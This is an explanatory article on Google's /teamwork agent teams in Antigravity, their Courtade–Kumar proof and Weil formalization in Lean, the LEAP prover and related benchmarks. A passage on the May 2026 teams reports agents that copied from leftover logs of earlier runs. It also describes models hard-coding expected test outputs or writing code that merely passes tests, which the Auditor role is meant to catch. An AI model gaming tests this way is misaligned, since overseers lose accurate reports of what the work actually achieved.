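# Mathematical results from Google's /teamwork agent teams

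## What Google reported in November 2026

/teamwork is a command in Antigravity, Google's platform for writing software with AI. It sets a team of AI agents to work on one long task. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a search engine or a program that checks proofs. During 2026, Google's researchers also gave these teams open problems in mathematics. Vahab Mirrokni, a vice president at Google Research, signed its report on the results, *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork*, on 13 November 2026.

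Two mathematical results stand out. One is a proof of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which Thomas Courtade and Gowtham Kumar posed in 2013. It concerns how much a single yes-or-no fact about a string of random bits can reveal about a noisy copy of that string. The other is a version of the proof of the Weil conjectures, which are about counting the solutions of polynomial equations in finite number systems. Mathematicians finished proving them in 1974, and Google's agents wrote the proof out in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The table is based on *Google laat AI-agentteams een wiskundig vermoeden uit 2013 helpen bewijzen* (2026), an account of the report by the Dutch news site WATTBA.

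| Problem | Status before the work | Model | Lean code | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtade–Kumar conjecture | open since 2013 | Gemini 4 Argon and earlier Gemini models | 50 million lines | researchers from Google and three universities, with agents |
| Weil conjectures | proved; Pierre Deligne supplied the last part in 1974 | Gemini 4 Argon | about 1.8 million lines | the agent team by itself |

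The report also covers chemistry, machine-learning engineering and systems software. For systems software, Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Antigravity* how agents translated the remaining C++ code of the operating-system kernel Zircon into about 800,000 lines of Rust in two weeks.

The Courtade–Kumar proof had appeared two months earlier, in September, in *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* by Chen, Gohari and colleagues (2026). Three of its seven authors work at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and four at Google. Two of the Google authors also hold university posts, at the University of Southern California and Carnegie Mellon. Mirrokni, who announced the result in November, is one of the four Google authors. Other groups had proofs at almost the same time. *On the most informative Boolean function under noise* (2026) lists three sets of authors, including Chen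 and colleagues, who first posted their proofs on 21 and 22 September, and adds a fourth proof.

Those dates raise the question of whether Argon contributed to the proof. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an article in the Polish technology magazine iMagazine, reports that Google presented the model on 1 October. By then the proof was online, and according to *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted work in information theory, a revision of 24 September already reported a complete Lean check. If Argon did part of that work, Google's researchers must have had it before the public did, which is plausible. But Chen and colleagues credit only "Gemini", with no version, for the mathematical exploration and "a variety of AI models" for the Lean code, and they mention that some human collaborators also used Anthropic and OpenAI models. The model column for this row is therefore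 based on Google's later account.

Cornelißen notes that Google did not report how many tokens or how much money any of the projects used. The only figure for effort in circulation comes from *谷歌宣布扩展Antigravity多智能体系统，其Teamwork-LEAP完成韦伊猜想形式化* (2026), a short machine-written item on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. It puts the Weil project at about 28,800 calls but does not explain what counts as a call. It gives the same 1.8 million lines as WATTBA.

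### Antigravity and its agents

Google launched Antigravity alongside its Gemini 3 model in November 2025, as Smith (2025) reported in *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained*. Kevin Hou, who led Antigravity's product engineering, described it that week in the AI Engineer talk *Defying Gravity*. Antigravity combines a code editor, a browser and an "Agent Manager", where users can direct agents and inspect their work while the agents carry out longer tasks.

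An agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a message and stops. The model picks an action, such as opening a file, running a program or looking something up. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the output, which the model uses to pick the next action. An agent that writes a faulty line of Lean gets an error message and can try again without human supervision, hundreds of times if necessary.

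An agent team is a group of agents with different roles that work on one task under a coordinating agent. For example, one agent might draft a solution while another looks for mistakes in it. In an August 2026 post, Google (2026) described the feature, then called Teamwork, as a framework in which such teams work together and criticize each other's work for hours or days. A user copied a description of an earlier version into a Google developer forum under the title *The /teamwork-preview slash command*. According to that description, the user states a high-level goal and the platform handles coordination, retries and error recovery. Only subscribers to Google's Ultra plan could use that preview. Since November, outside users have been able to run /teamwork with Gemini 4 models, and WATTBA reports that Google is offering 10,000 university researchers six months of free access to the top tier.

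### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians and leave out the steps that a trained reader can supply. This mostly works, but errors get through, and no one can personally check every earlier result that a new paper relies on. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, mathematicians usually cope by trusting papers by people they know or in journals they respect. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, lets a computer check proofs instead. In the current version, definitions, statements and proofs are all code, and compiling the code checks each proof against its statement, as *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains.

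Here is a complete Lean theorem:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) :=
  hm.add hn
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if the natural numbers m and n are both even, then m + n is even. The names hm and hn refer to the assumptions that m is even and that n is even. The last line is the proof, which applies an existing lemma from Lean's library, that the sum of two even things is even, to these two assumptions.

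The lemma is a more general form of the theorem, and a great deal of Lean code relies on lemmas in this way. Someone proved this one from the definition: a number is even if it equals r + r for some r, and adding r + r to s + s gives r + s twice. Anyone can now cite it by name. If `Even (m + n)` is changed to `Odd (m + n)`, Lean rejects the file. To know what the theorem claims, a human reader needs to read only the first two lines and the definition of `Even`. The third line doesn't change the claim, however long it is.

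The kernel is the part of Lean that does the final checking. Lean is a large program, and it includes tools that search for proofs automatically, but nobody has to trust those tools. Whether a person or a language model wrote a proof, Lean turns it into a fully explicit object and passes that to the kernel, a small program that only checks whether every step obeys the rules of the logic.

The library is Mathlib, the shared collection of mathematics already written in Lean. Mathematicians call translating a proof into a language like Lean "formalization", and it was slow before people used AI for it. In June 2025 the Simons Foundation brought together 57 postdocs, graduate students and other early-career researchers for a two-week workshop. One of their projects was to formalize the prime number theorem, a result first proved in 1896 that describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers.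 Volunteers had already been working on it on weekends, and a group at the workshop needed another five eight-hour days to finish it.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's model Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days on a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. The formalization took 13 million lines, more than five times the size of the Mathlib library, so Mathlib has fewer than 2.6 million lines. Google's Weil formalization, at 1.8 million lines, is therefore of the same order of magnitude as Mathlib, and the Courtade–Kumar code is at least nineteen times as large as Mathlib.

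Length does not reliably indicate mathematical depth, though. Proving the Weil conjectures took decades of new algebraic geometry, while the Courtade–Kumar proof fits in one long paper. The most likely reason for the gap in length is that Chen and colleagues prove their key inequality partly by computation. They divide the parameter space into many small boxes and verify the inequality on each one, and their Lean code includes all these numerical certificates. The paper's own computation covers 45,425 separate intervals for a single group of auxiliary estimates.

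### New proofs, formalized proofs and reproduced results

A successful check in Lean shows that a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is interesting. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University who co-led the workshop, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but of no interest. The check also doesn't show whether the theorem had already been proved or who had the ideas, so results proved by AI and checked in Lean can be very different achievements.

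Finding a new proof is the kind of task most people have in mind. Nobody has the argument yet, the statement may be false, and nobody can tell in advance which method will work, or whether any existing one will. The Courtade–Kumar proof is an example, though it built on a method the Hong Kong authors had already published. That method reduced an important special case to a single inequality, which they could not prove.

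Formalizing a known proof starts from a text that experts already accept. The Poincaré formalization, for example, follows a 2007 monograph. Formalizers must supply every step that the human authors skipped and build whatever background the library lacks, which can be a huge job. The finished formalization gives near-certainty about an old theorem, and perhaps code that others can reuse. Google's Weil result and the Claude formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem are both of this kind.

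Some mathematicians want more than certainty from formalization. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) defends using "formalization" to mean "illuminating the process", distilling an argument until people and machines can read it equally well. But 1.8 million lines seem unlikely to do that for a human reader.

To reproduce a published result, a system gets the statement of a theorem whose proof is already in print and has to prove it. Success is evidence about the system's ability, but it adds little to mathematics unless the new proof is better than the published one. The model may also have seen the published proof during training.

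TCS-Bench is a test of this sort, with tasks drawn from papers at FOCS, STOC and SODA, the leading conferences in theoretical computer science. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.0% accuracy on it with the agent system that Antigravity now offers as its "Long Proof" pattern. Google has also used agent teams outside mathematics. In May 2026, one used published research to build a small, playable version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself.

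Of the two November results, the Weil work is only a formalization, while the Courtade–Kumar work is both a new proof and a formalization of that proof. Neither is a reproduction. A new proof and its formalization need different evidence. The 50 million lines bear on whether the proof is correct, but establishing that it was new requires searching the literature, which a proof checker doesn't do. These kinds of result are easy to confuse. A single sentence in Google's August post covers both the agents' solutions to seven open problems, which are new proofs, and their 71% score on TCS-Bench, which is reproduction.

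### How much the people did

The published accounts do not quite match on how much humans contributed. Mirrokni's report says, "All of this work is done in collaboration with human experts." WATTBA, relaying Google, says /teamwork and Argon formalized the Weil conjectures in Lean entirely by themselves. Both can be true if collaboration means that human experts set the questions and judge the results, as WATTBA describes elsewhere in the same article. Somebody at Google chose the Weil conjectures as the target and decided when the job was finished, even if no person worked on the code in between. An autonomous formalization also involves less than an autonomous discovery would, because Deligne and the mathematicians before him had supplied the ideas.

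Chen and colleagues give a fuller account of how people and AI contributed to the work on Courtade–Kumar. They write that AI generated the "overwhelming majority" of the new ideas and results in their paper, and that human and AI contributions were both critical. At some points people had to tell the system which parameters to use or which estimates were still missing. At other points it ran without human input, including during the step from balanced functions, which answer yes exactly half the time, to all other functions.

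## How the agent teams work on a proof

### The teams of May 2026

Google introduced Antigravity's agent teams in May 2026 with an operating system that one team had built. Its engineers gave the team a single prompt, asking for a working system that could run FreeDoom, a free version of the video game Doom. *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)* (Google, 2026) reports that the job took 93 subagents, which are agents started by another agent, and 15,314 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. It would have cost $916.92 at public prices. The system was basic, with no floating-point arithmetic or sandboxing, but the engineers could play Doom on it.

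An earlier run had finished suspiciously fast, and the engineers found that the agents had consulted conversations left over from past runs. A fresh run without those logs also succeeded, and Google counts only that run.

Google then added safeguards against cheating, chiefly an agent called the Auditor. When a task is too hard, a language model may write the output a test expects straight into the program, or write code that passes the tests but does nothing else. The Auditor looks for signs of this in the code, which is separate from checking whether the code is correct. The team also has to pass a final audit before anyone tells the user the job is done.

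This doesn't quite fit the incident, because code copied from an old conversation is real and works, so an audit for faked outputs could easily miss it. To prevent copying, Google has to keep the old logs out of reach or set rules about what agents may reuse. According to *Google 又把 Agent 玩出新高度*, a December 2026 article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, /teamwork now has such rules in three verification modes. "Development" allows ordinary reuse of code, "Demo" restricts what the core logic may reuse from outside, and "Benchmark" requires the agents to build everything independently, under strict checks. The distinction matters in mathematics too, since a Lean check can't detect copying.

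The May team had seven roles. The Sentinel dealt with the user and supervised the project but made no technical decisions. The Orchestrator split the job into milestones and started other agents, but never wrote code. Explorers studied the requirements and earlier logs and proposed strategies, which Workers carried out. A Reviewer checked the Workers' design and the edge cases, a Critic ran tests designed to break the result, and the Auditor looked for cheating. The agents that wrote the code never decided whether it was finished. Google built the team from standard Antigravity parts and many thousands of lines of prompts.

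### One theorem, many agents

By November the roles had changed somewhat. A theorem far too simple to need a team can show what each role does: the difference of two odd squares is always divisible by 8. For example, 7² − 3² = 40.

According to 雷峰网, a run begins with a main agent and the user agreeing on the goal, the scope, what the team must deliver and the conditions for accepting it. The agent writes these into a task description that the user can review. Here the goal might be a proof for all odd integers, and the deliverable a Lean file. The conditions might be that Lean accepts the file, no step is missing and nobody has altered the statement. Once the user confirms, the Sentinel passes the project to the Project Orchestrator.

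The Project Orchestrator divides the work into milestones and records which depends on which. Call the odd numbers a = 2r + 1 and b = 2s + 1. Multiplying out gives

a² − b² = 4 · [r(r + 1) − s(s + 1)].

One of any two consecutive integers is even, so r(r + 1) and s(s + 1) are both even. Their difference is therefore even, and four times an even number is divisible by 8. The proof has three milestones: the formula, the fact about consecutive integers, and the final step, which depends on both.

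Explorers do research with read-only access. One might search Mathlib and find that the fact about consecutive integers is already there. Workers write the proofs. Suppose a Worker mistakenly writes the difference as 4(r² − s²). The Critic checks the reasoning, and might redo the algebra and notice the lost terms. The Challenger, a role that the May team lacked, looks for counterexamples and failures at the boundaries. It could try r = 1 and s = 0, which means a = 3 and b = 1. The true difference is 8 but the formula gives 4, which shows that the formula is wrong without redoing the algebra.

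The Auditor then compares the claims with the record of what the agents did. For instance, if a Worker reported that Lean had accepted a file, the record should contain that Lean run. Finally, the Success Auditor, also new since May, tests the result from end to end.

All of these agents are language models, though, and a Critic may well miss the same errors as a Worker. Google therefore relies on what it calls falsifiers, automatic checks that can reject an agent's work. Cornelißen lists Google's examples: a test suite, a simulator, Lean, and hardware counters that measure a program's performance. Several agents can try different solutions at the same time, and the falsifiers show which ones work.

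A falsifier checks only what it measures. When a team rewrote Google's video decoder libgav1 in about 170,000 lines of Rust, the new version reproduced the original's output bit for bit but at first ran four times slower. It became 20 to 30 percent faster than the original only after the agents received profiling tools and a speed target. Programs can check less of a proof written in ordinary prose. The Challenger can test the proof's formulas on numbers, but no program can certify the whole argument until someone translates it into Lean.

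### Patterns and the written project state

Each team follows what Google calls a pattern. According to 雷峰网, a pattern specifies the roles, what each role may access, what a stage must deliver before the next can start, and the fallback if a stage fails. The framework selects a pattern to suit the task. "Distributed Coding" is for work across many files, "Iterative Coding" is for changes to tightly connected code, and "Long Proof" is for mathematics.

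雷峰网 doesn't list the stages of Long Proof, but it explains the problem such patterns are meant to prevent. A lemma that one agent finds can change the whole route of a proof. If each agent produced its own piece and a main agent combined them, the project could easily become inconsistent. Under the general scheme, a team working on the theorem about odd squares wouldn't let Explorers edit the proof, would wait to start the final step until both earlier milestones had passed their checks, and would return to planning if it found a counterexample.

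Cornelißen gives more detail on "Rewrite", a related pattern for translating software. The team translates a module only once everything it depends on compiles, then tests it against the original test suite, which the agents may not change. Long Proof presumably treats lemmas in much the same way, since lemmas also depend on one another and the statement being proved must not change.

The agents hand each other a written project state instead of their chat history. This state is kept in files in a shared workspace and contains the goal, plan, progress, dependencies and records of checks. Each agent receives only the files and tools it needs for its current task.

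A language model can take in only so much text at once, and long runs produce enormous amounts of it. The calls in the May run used over 2.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 170,000 per call, counting output and text that the model reread from its cache. That team's Orchestrator therefore counted the subagents it started and replaced itself when it reached a set limit. According to Google, the Orchestrator wrote its complete state into handoff files, stopped its background tasks and started a successor with the same goals and permissions. Agents also kept progress files, which a scheduled job inspected. If a file went too long without an update, the Sentinel shut down the agent responsible and started a new one.

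A chat history is long, and it is also in chronological order. The false formula 4(r² − s²) may appear in it a dozen times before anyone refutes it, so an agent reading the log has to work out which claims still hold. A state file can simply list the formula as refuted, with the counterexample beside it. But if the file lists a false lemma as proved, an agent without the history has little reason to doubt it. If the lemma is in Lean, any agent can run the check again.

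In *The /teamwork-preview slash command*, a user complains that a run can generate 30 to 50 or more of these files, and that their formatting alone wastes tens of thousands of tokens per cycle. That is a small amount compared with 2.6 billion tokens.

### LEAP

In June 2026, Google published a method that a Worker could use to prove a lemma in Lean. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that has an ordinary language model, without special training in Lean, plan a proof, try it, and split it into smaller pieces if it fails. Google has since combined LEAP with /teamwork; 金融界 attributes the Weil formalization to "Teamwork-LEAP".

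LEAP works like this:

1. It records the theorem, as a Lean statement, as the first goal in a graph.
2. It picks an open goal and looks up related lemmas in the graph. The model writes an informal proof in ordinary mathematical language and translates it into Lean, and the Lean compiler checks the translation.
3. If Lean returns an error message, the model uses the message, and a search through Mathlib, to repair the proof.
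4. If the repairs don't work, the model writes an informal plan that reduces the goal to several lemmas, and turns the plan into a Lean sketch. The sketch has to prove the goal completely from the lemmas. Only the lemmas themselves may still contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
5. Lean checks the sketch. A language model acting as reviewer then judges whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the goal. If not, LEAP looks for another plan.
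6. LEAP adds the lemmas to the graph as new goals, provided that no lemma ends up depending on itself, and returns to step 2.

A goal can have several sketches, and LEAP needs only one of them to work. To complete a sketch, it has to prove every lemma in it, and there are usually several. This structure is called an AND–OR graph. LEAP explores it depth first, following one approach downwards and backing up when it gets stuck.

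The theorem about odd squares is so easy that LEAP would probably prove it at the first attempt. Suppose, though, that the model begins by handing it to `omega`, a Lean tool for linear arithmetic. That fails, because squares are not linear. Suppose the repairs fail as well. The model then falls back on the plan from above and writes a sketch:

```lean
lemma consecutive (k : ℤ) : (2 : ℤ) ∣ k * (k + 1) := by
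  sorry

theorem odd_squares (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    (8 : ℤ) ∣ a ^ 2 - b ^ 2 := by
  obtain ⟨r, rfl⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, rfl⟩ := hb
  obtain ⟨u, hu⟩ := consecutive r
  obtain ⟨v, hv⟩ := consecutive s
  exact ⟨u - v, by linear_combination 4 * hu - 4 * hv⟩
```

The symbol ∣ means "divides". The first two `obtain` lines write a as 2r + 1 and b as 2s + 1. The next two apply the lemma twice, so that r(r + 1) = 2u and s(s + 1) = 2v. The last line states that a² − b² is 8 times u − v, and has Lean check the algebra. The proof of the theorem is complete except for the lemma, which contains the only `sorry`, so the reviewer only has to decide whether the lemma is easier than the theorem, and it plainly is.

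The lemma now becomes a goal of its own. Perhaps the model remembers that Mathlib has this fact but gets the name slightly wrong, and writes `Int.even_mul_self_succ`. Lean replies that it knows no such name. A search turns up the right one, `Int.even_mul_succ_self`, and the repaired proof fits on a single line:

```lean
  exact (Int.even_mul_succ_self k).two_dvd
```

Proving the lemma completes the proof of the theorem. The lemma stays in the graph, where other branches can reuse it. If another branch later needs the fact that an odd square leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8, its sketch will contain 4r(r + 1) and can use the same lemma. The model may also propose lemmas that its current sketch doesn't need, in case they help later.

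The reviewer in step 5 is needed because Lean only checks that the goal follows from the lemmas, and a lemma that merely restates the goal passes that check. Kung and colleagues show a case where the model unfolded the definitions in a goal, called the result a lemma, and then folded them back, which produced a new "subgoal" identical to the original goal. Without the reviewer, LEAP treated this as progress and repeated the same steps until its budget ran out.

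### Competition problems

Kung and colleagues ran their main tests with Gemini 3.1 Pro. LEAP received the Lean statement of each problem but no written solution, and it had two complete runs per problem.

One test was the 2025 Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates in North America. The median score on its twelve problems was 2 points out of 120, and the best was 110. LEAP solved all twelve. Without LEAP, the same model had to write each proof all at once and solved none in 128 independent attempts per problem. Aristotle, a specialized theorem-proving system that had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, solved nine.

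Two other agent systems, Numina-Lean-Agent and Axiom, had already reported solving all twelve problems, so LEAP's perfect score doesn't distinguish it from them. LEAP's reported total running time was shorter, at 822 minutes, compared with 2,682 for Axiom and 3,889 for Numina. But the three systems used different models and settings, so the times are weak evidence of which design is better.

The systems differ more clearly on the other test, Lean-IMO-Bench, which has 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, split evenly into Basic and Advanced. Lean experts translated every statement by hand. The table shows the number of problems solved, calculated from the published percentages.

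| System | Model | Attempts per problem | Basic (of 30) | Advanced (of 30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, whole proof at once | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 128 | 6 | 1 | 7 (12%) |
| none, whole proof at once | Goedel-Prover-V2, specialized for Lean | 128 | 3 | 0 | 3 (5%) |
| Hilbert | Goedel-Prover-V2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 11 | 2 | 13 (22%) |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 13 | 7 | 20 (33%) |
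| Aristotle | its own specialized components | 2 | 23 | 6 | 29 (48%) |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 23 | 13 | 36 (60%) |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 25 | 17 | 42 (70%) |

Kung and colleagues write that LEAP raised the solve rate of general models from under 10% to 70%. Their detailed results show a starting rate of just under 12%, which makes the gain only slightly smaller. The comparison with Aristotle's 48% is fair but incomplete, because Numina with Opus 4.5 came closer to LEAP, at 60%.

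Of the 18 problems LEAP failed to solve, 12 were in geometry, where every system did badly because olympiad geometry is awkward to express in Lean. The other six were Advanced problems in combinatorics. LEAP solved every problem in algebra and number theory.

For this model, at least, the hard part of working alone was writing a long piece of Lean without a mistake, rather than finding the mathematical idea. Kung and colleagues gave it a correct informal proof of each problem and asked only for a translation into Lean. In 128 attempts it still solved only 20% of the Basic problems and 3.3% of the Advanced ones, the same rates as without the informal proofs.

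Outside competitions, LEAP proved part of a problem by Donald Knuth about cycles in a graph, in over 5,000 lines of Lean. It also solved all nine of the Paul Erdős problems it was tried on, without web search or reference proofs. Another Google system, AlphaProof Nexus, had already solved those nine, which came from a larger collection, so LEAP's perfect record covers only problems that an AI was known to be able to solve.

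### Whether the team helps beyond the model

A better score could come from a better model, more computation or the way the harness organizes the work. A better model can't explain LEAP's score, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 7, 20 or 42 of the 60 problems depending on the software around it. The 20 comes from an adaptation of Numina, which normally uses Opus 4.5, so switching to Gemini may have put it at a disadvantage. But LEAP also ran once with Opus 4.5 on the Basic problems, again with Gemini 3.1 Pro as a discussion partner, and solved 27 of 30, against Numina's 23.

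More computation is harder to rule out as an explanation. One LEAP run can involve a great many calls to the model, so two runs and 128 single attempts don't necessarily use the same amount of computation. Kung and colleagues also ran ablations, tests in which they removed one part at a time or ran it alone. One test kept only the loop of steps 2 and 3, giving Gemini a single attempt at each Basic problem and up to 20 repairs based on Lean's error messages. It solved 11 of 30 problems, compared with 6 for the 128 independent attempts. Using the error messages evidently helped more than making another hundred independent attempts. The same loop did not help Goedel-Prover, the specialized model, which solved 2 problems instead of 3.

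Reusing lemmas also helped. When Kung and colleagues replaced the graph with a tree, in which branches can't share lemmas, LEAP solved 22 Basic problems instead of 25 and 12 Advanced problems instead of 17. Differences this small could partly be luck. The evidence for the reviewer is even weaker because it comes from one Putnam problem, A5, which LEAP proved within two runs with the reviewer but failed to prove in eight runs without it.

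LEAP's ablations support using feedback from a checker, a memory of proved lemmas and perhaps a second opinion on the plan. /teamwork has versions of all of these, but a single agent could have them too. LEAP's results don't show that a team of agents working in parallel is better than one agent, because LEAP is hardly a team in that sense. One model acts as planner, prover and reviewer in turn, and the search follows one branch at a time.

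Direct evidence on teams is mixed. Before Google had released any of this work, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., December 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 180 configurations, with the same tools and token budget for each. On financial analysis, which splits into parts that agents can do side by side, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than the single agent. On tasks that require reasoning one step after another, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams also stopped outperforming the single agent once it could solve about 45% of a task's problems by itself.

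Those were 2025 models, and none of the tasks was a mathematical proof. The budget was also fixed, so every token that agents spent on messages to each other was one they couldn't spend on the problem. Google's teams have no such limit when they run for days on an open problem. An experiment with equal budgets can't show whether a team eventually gets further than a single agent would, which is what matters to someone who wants the proof and can pay for it. Google's August post doesn't show this either, because it gives a TCS-Bench score for the team, which ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, but none for the same model working alone.

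Google's own records point to the same conclusion as the 2025 experiments, at least for software. While building /boost, a lighter command for everyday programming released with /teamwork in November, Google's researchers reviewed old runs. Cornelißen reports that they found tightly coupled code comes out better when agents implement and revise it in sequence than when they divide it up and work in parallel. Even so, /boost has a phase of "parallel execution & verification" between the planning and the final synthesis, according to Google's manual page for the command, *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)*.

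Once Lean has accepted a sketch, each lemma has a fixed statement, and how an agent proves it doesn't affect the rest of the project. Ten Workers could therefore prove ten lemmas without communicating. Definitions and the overall plan require more coordination, because changing a definition can break every lemma that mentions it, and one false lemma in the plan can invalidate everything that depends on it. A large team should therefore be better suited to a long formalization of a known theorem, where the literature provides the plan, than to the search for a new proof, at least until that search has produced a plan.

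The balance may also shift as models improve. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro could not build the operating system but the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash could, so no arrangement of roles made up for the weaker model. Google asked in that post whether smarter models would force it to rethink the whole orchestration. The LEAP ablations date from the Gemini 3 generation, while most of the November results come from Gemini 4 Argon. A model that writes long stretches of Lean without errors would need the repair loop less, though it would still have to keep track of which lemmas it had proved.

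## August 2026: seven open problems in theoretical computer science

On 31 August 2026, Google announced that its agent teams had solved seven open problems "across top venues (FOCS, JMLR)". Some of the problems were raised in earlier papers published at FOCS and in JMLR, a machine-learning journal, but Google's answers were not published in either venue. The post names only four of the seven problems. Lin and colleagues developed Stellar Colosseum, the system that became Antigravity's Long Proof pattern. They describe five new results and two case studies, including the four that Google names.

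| Problem | State of knowledge before | What the agents added |
|---|---|---|
| Knuth's cycles | an answer for every size, with an intricate construction for even sizes | proofs for two simpler constructions |
| Prefix-matrix factorization | upper and lower bounds that grow at different rates | a lower bound close to the upper bound |
| Strong coresets | a sampling rule with a large bound on the sample size | a much smaller bound |
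| Sparse least squares | an algorithm, and a conjecture that no fast algorithm does much better | a proof for least squares, under an unproven assumption |
| Single-vector embeddings | upper and lower bounds far apart | a lower bound close to the upper bound |
| Hadamard quantization | a method with two stages | a method with one stage and a smaller error bound |
| Erdős's unit-distance problem | a counterexample from an OpenAI model | a draft with a similar argument, written offline |

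"Seven open problems" is therefore an overstatement. The unit-distance conjecture had already been resolved, and Knuth's question had been answered in March, although a neater version still lacked a proof.

WATTBA reports that human experts approved six of the proofs and that Lean checked the seventh, which is more than forty pages long. According to Google's post, the seventh is the proof for Knuth's cycles. The experts who checked the prefix-matrix factorization proof were the paper's own three authors.

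### Knuth's cycles

Donald Knuth came across this problem while preparing a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. It concerns a directed graph whose vertices are the triples ijk of integers from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows (arcs) leave each vertex: one raises i by 1, one raises j and one raises k, with m − 1 wrapping around to 0. The graph therefore has m³ vertices and 3m³ arcs. Knuth asked whether, for every m greater than 2, the arcs can be split into three directed cycles that each visit every vertex exactly once.

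For m = 3 there are 27 vertices and 81 arcs, so each of the three cycles has to use 27 arcs. To visit every vertex, a cycle has to switch between coordinates, and at every vertex the three cycles have to leave by different arcs. Grouping the arcs by the coordinate they raise doesn't work, because the arcs that raise i lead from 000 to 100, 200 and back to 000, forming nine separate cycles of three vertices each.

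The following rules do the job. Let s be the remainder when i + j + k is divided by 3.

| At a vertex with | Cycle A raises | Cycle B raises | Cycle C raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 and j = 2 | i | j | k |
| s = 0 and j ≠ 2 | k | j | i |
| s = 1 and i = 2 | k | i | j |
| s = 1 and i ≠ 2 | j | i | k |
| s = 2 and i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = 2 and i ≠ 0 | j | k | i |

Every row contains i, j and k once each, so the cycles never share an arc and together they use all 81. It remains to check that each set of 27 arcs forms one long cycle instead of several short ones. Here are the routes from 000, each of which returns to 000 after its last vertex:

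```text
A: 000 001 011 012 010 020 021 121 101
   111 112 122 102 100 110 120 220 221
   201 202 200 210 211 212 222 022 002

B: 000 010 110 111 121 221 222 202 002
   012 022 122 120 100 200 201 211 011
   021 001 101 102 112 212 210 220 020

C: 000 100 101 201 001 002 102 202 212
   012 112 110 210 010 011 111 211 221
   021 022 020 120 121 122 222 220 200
```

For m = 3, a reader can follow the arrows. A proof for all m needs a general reason why no route returns to its start before visiting every vertex. Cycle A suggests what such a reason looks like. It raises i only where s = 0 and j = 2, and for each value of i exactly one vertex meets both conditions. The cycle enters the vertices with i = 1 at 121, can leave them only from 120, and visits all nine before leaving.

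According to Grande AI Hub Digest's *Donald Knuth Spent Weeks on an Open Problem* (2026), Knuth had solved the case m = 3, and his colleague Filip Stappers had found solutions up to m = 16. In late February 2026 Stappers gave the general problem to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. After 31 explorations over about an hour, Claude found rules for all odd m. The table above shows those rules for m = 3. Engineer's Codex reports that Stappers tested the rules for every odd m from 3 to 101 and that Knuth then proved them by hand.

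The case of even m took a few days longer. *Claudes Cycles Final Version* (2026) credits Ho Boon Suan with using GPT-5.3-Codex to find a construction for all even m from 8 upwards. Ho tested it up to m = 2000, where the graph has 8 billion vertices, and GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof. Stappers's solutions already covered m = 4 and m = 6, so by early March Knuth's original question had a complete answer, most of it found by language models.

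That even-case construction was intricate, though. On 6 March Keston Aquino-Michaels presented a much simpler one, found through a search with several agents. Computer checks confirmed it up to m = 2000, but nobody had a proof for all even m. Google's team worked on this missing proof. Michael Brenner, Lin, Mirrokni and Woodruff also introduced a second simple construction. Colosseum wrote a 46-page proof for Aquino-Michaels's construction and a 75-page proof for the new one.

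The rules for even m are simple, but their proof is very long. Lin and colleagues explain that the rules have several exceptional cases at the boundaries, such as i = 0 and j = 2 above, and that the proof has to control how these interact for every even m at once.

The extent of the Lean check is less clear. In June, Kung and colleagues used LEAP to formalize what they call a key subproblem of Knuth's problem. Google's August post goes further, describing "Knuth's Cycles Conjecture" as verified in Lean, with proofs of over 40 pages. But in September Lin and colleagues still called both texts "proof drafts" and mentioned no Lean check when describing them. WATTBA describes a single proof of just over forty pages, which fits the 46-page text, so that is probably the one Lean accepted. The 75-page proof may not have been formally checked.

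### Prefix-matrix factorization

Suppose a website counts its visitors each day and wants to publish the running total without revealing whether any particular person visited. If it adds random noise to each daily count, the errors accumulate in the later totals. If it adds noise to each total instead, each one needs a lot of noise, because a single visitor affects every total from that day on.

A better method also keeps counts for blocks of two days, four days, eight days and so on. The total for the first seven days is then the sum of the counts for days 1–4, days 5–6 and day 7. Over eight days, each visitor affects only four counts, and no total needs more than three counts.

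All three methods are ways of factorizing one matrix. Let Q be the n × n matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. Multiplying Q by the list of daily counts gives the running totals. A factorization Q = AB splits this into two steps, in which B turns the daily counts into intermediate counts and A combines those into totals. Its cost is

cost = (largest Euclidean length of a row of A) × (largest sum of absolute values in a column of B).

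The column sum measures how much one visitor can change the intermediate counts, and the row length measures how the noise accumulates in a total. With standard Laplace noise, the largest mean squared error of any total is 2/ε² times the square of the product of these two quantities, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. This product also appears in the memory requirements of some algorithms that track ranks and medians in a stream of insertions and deletions.

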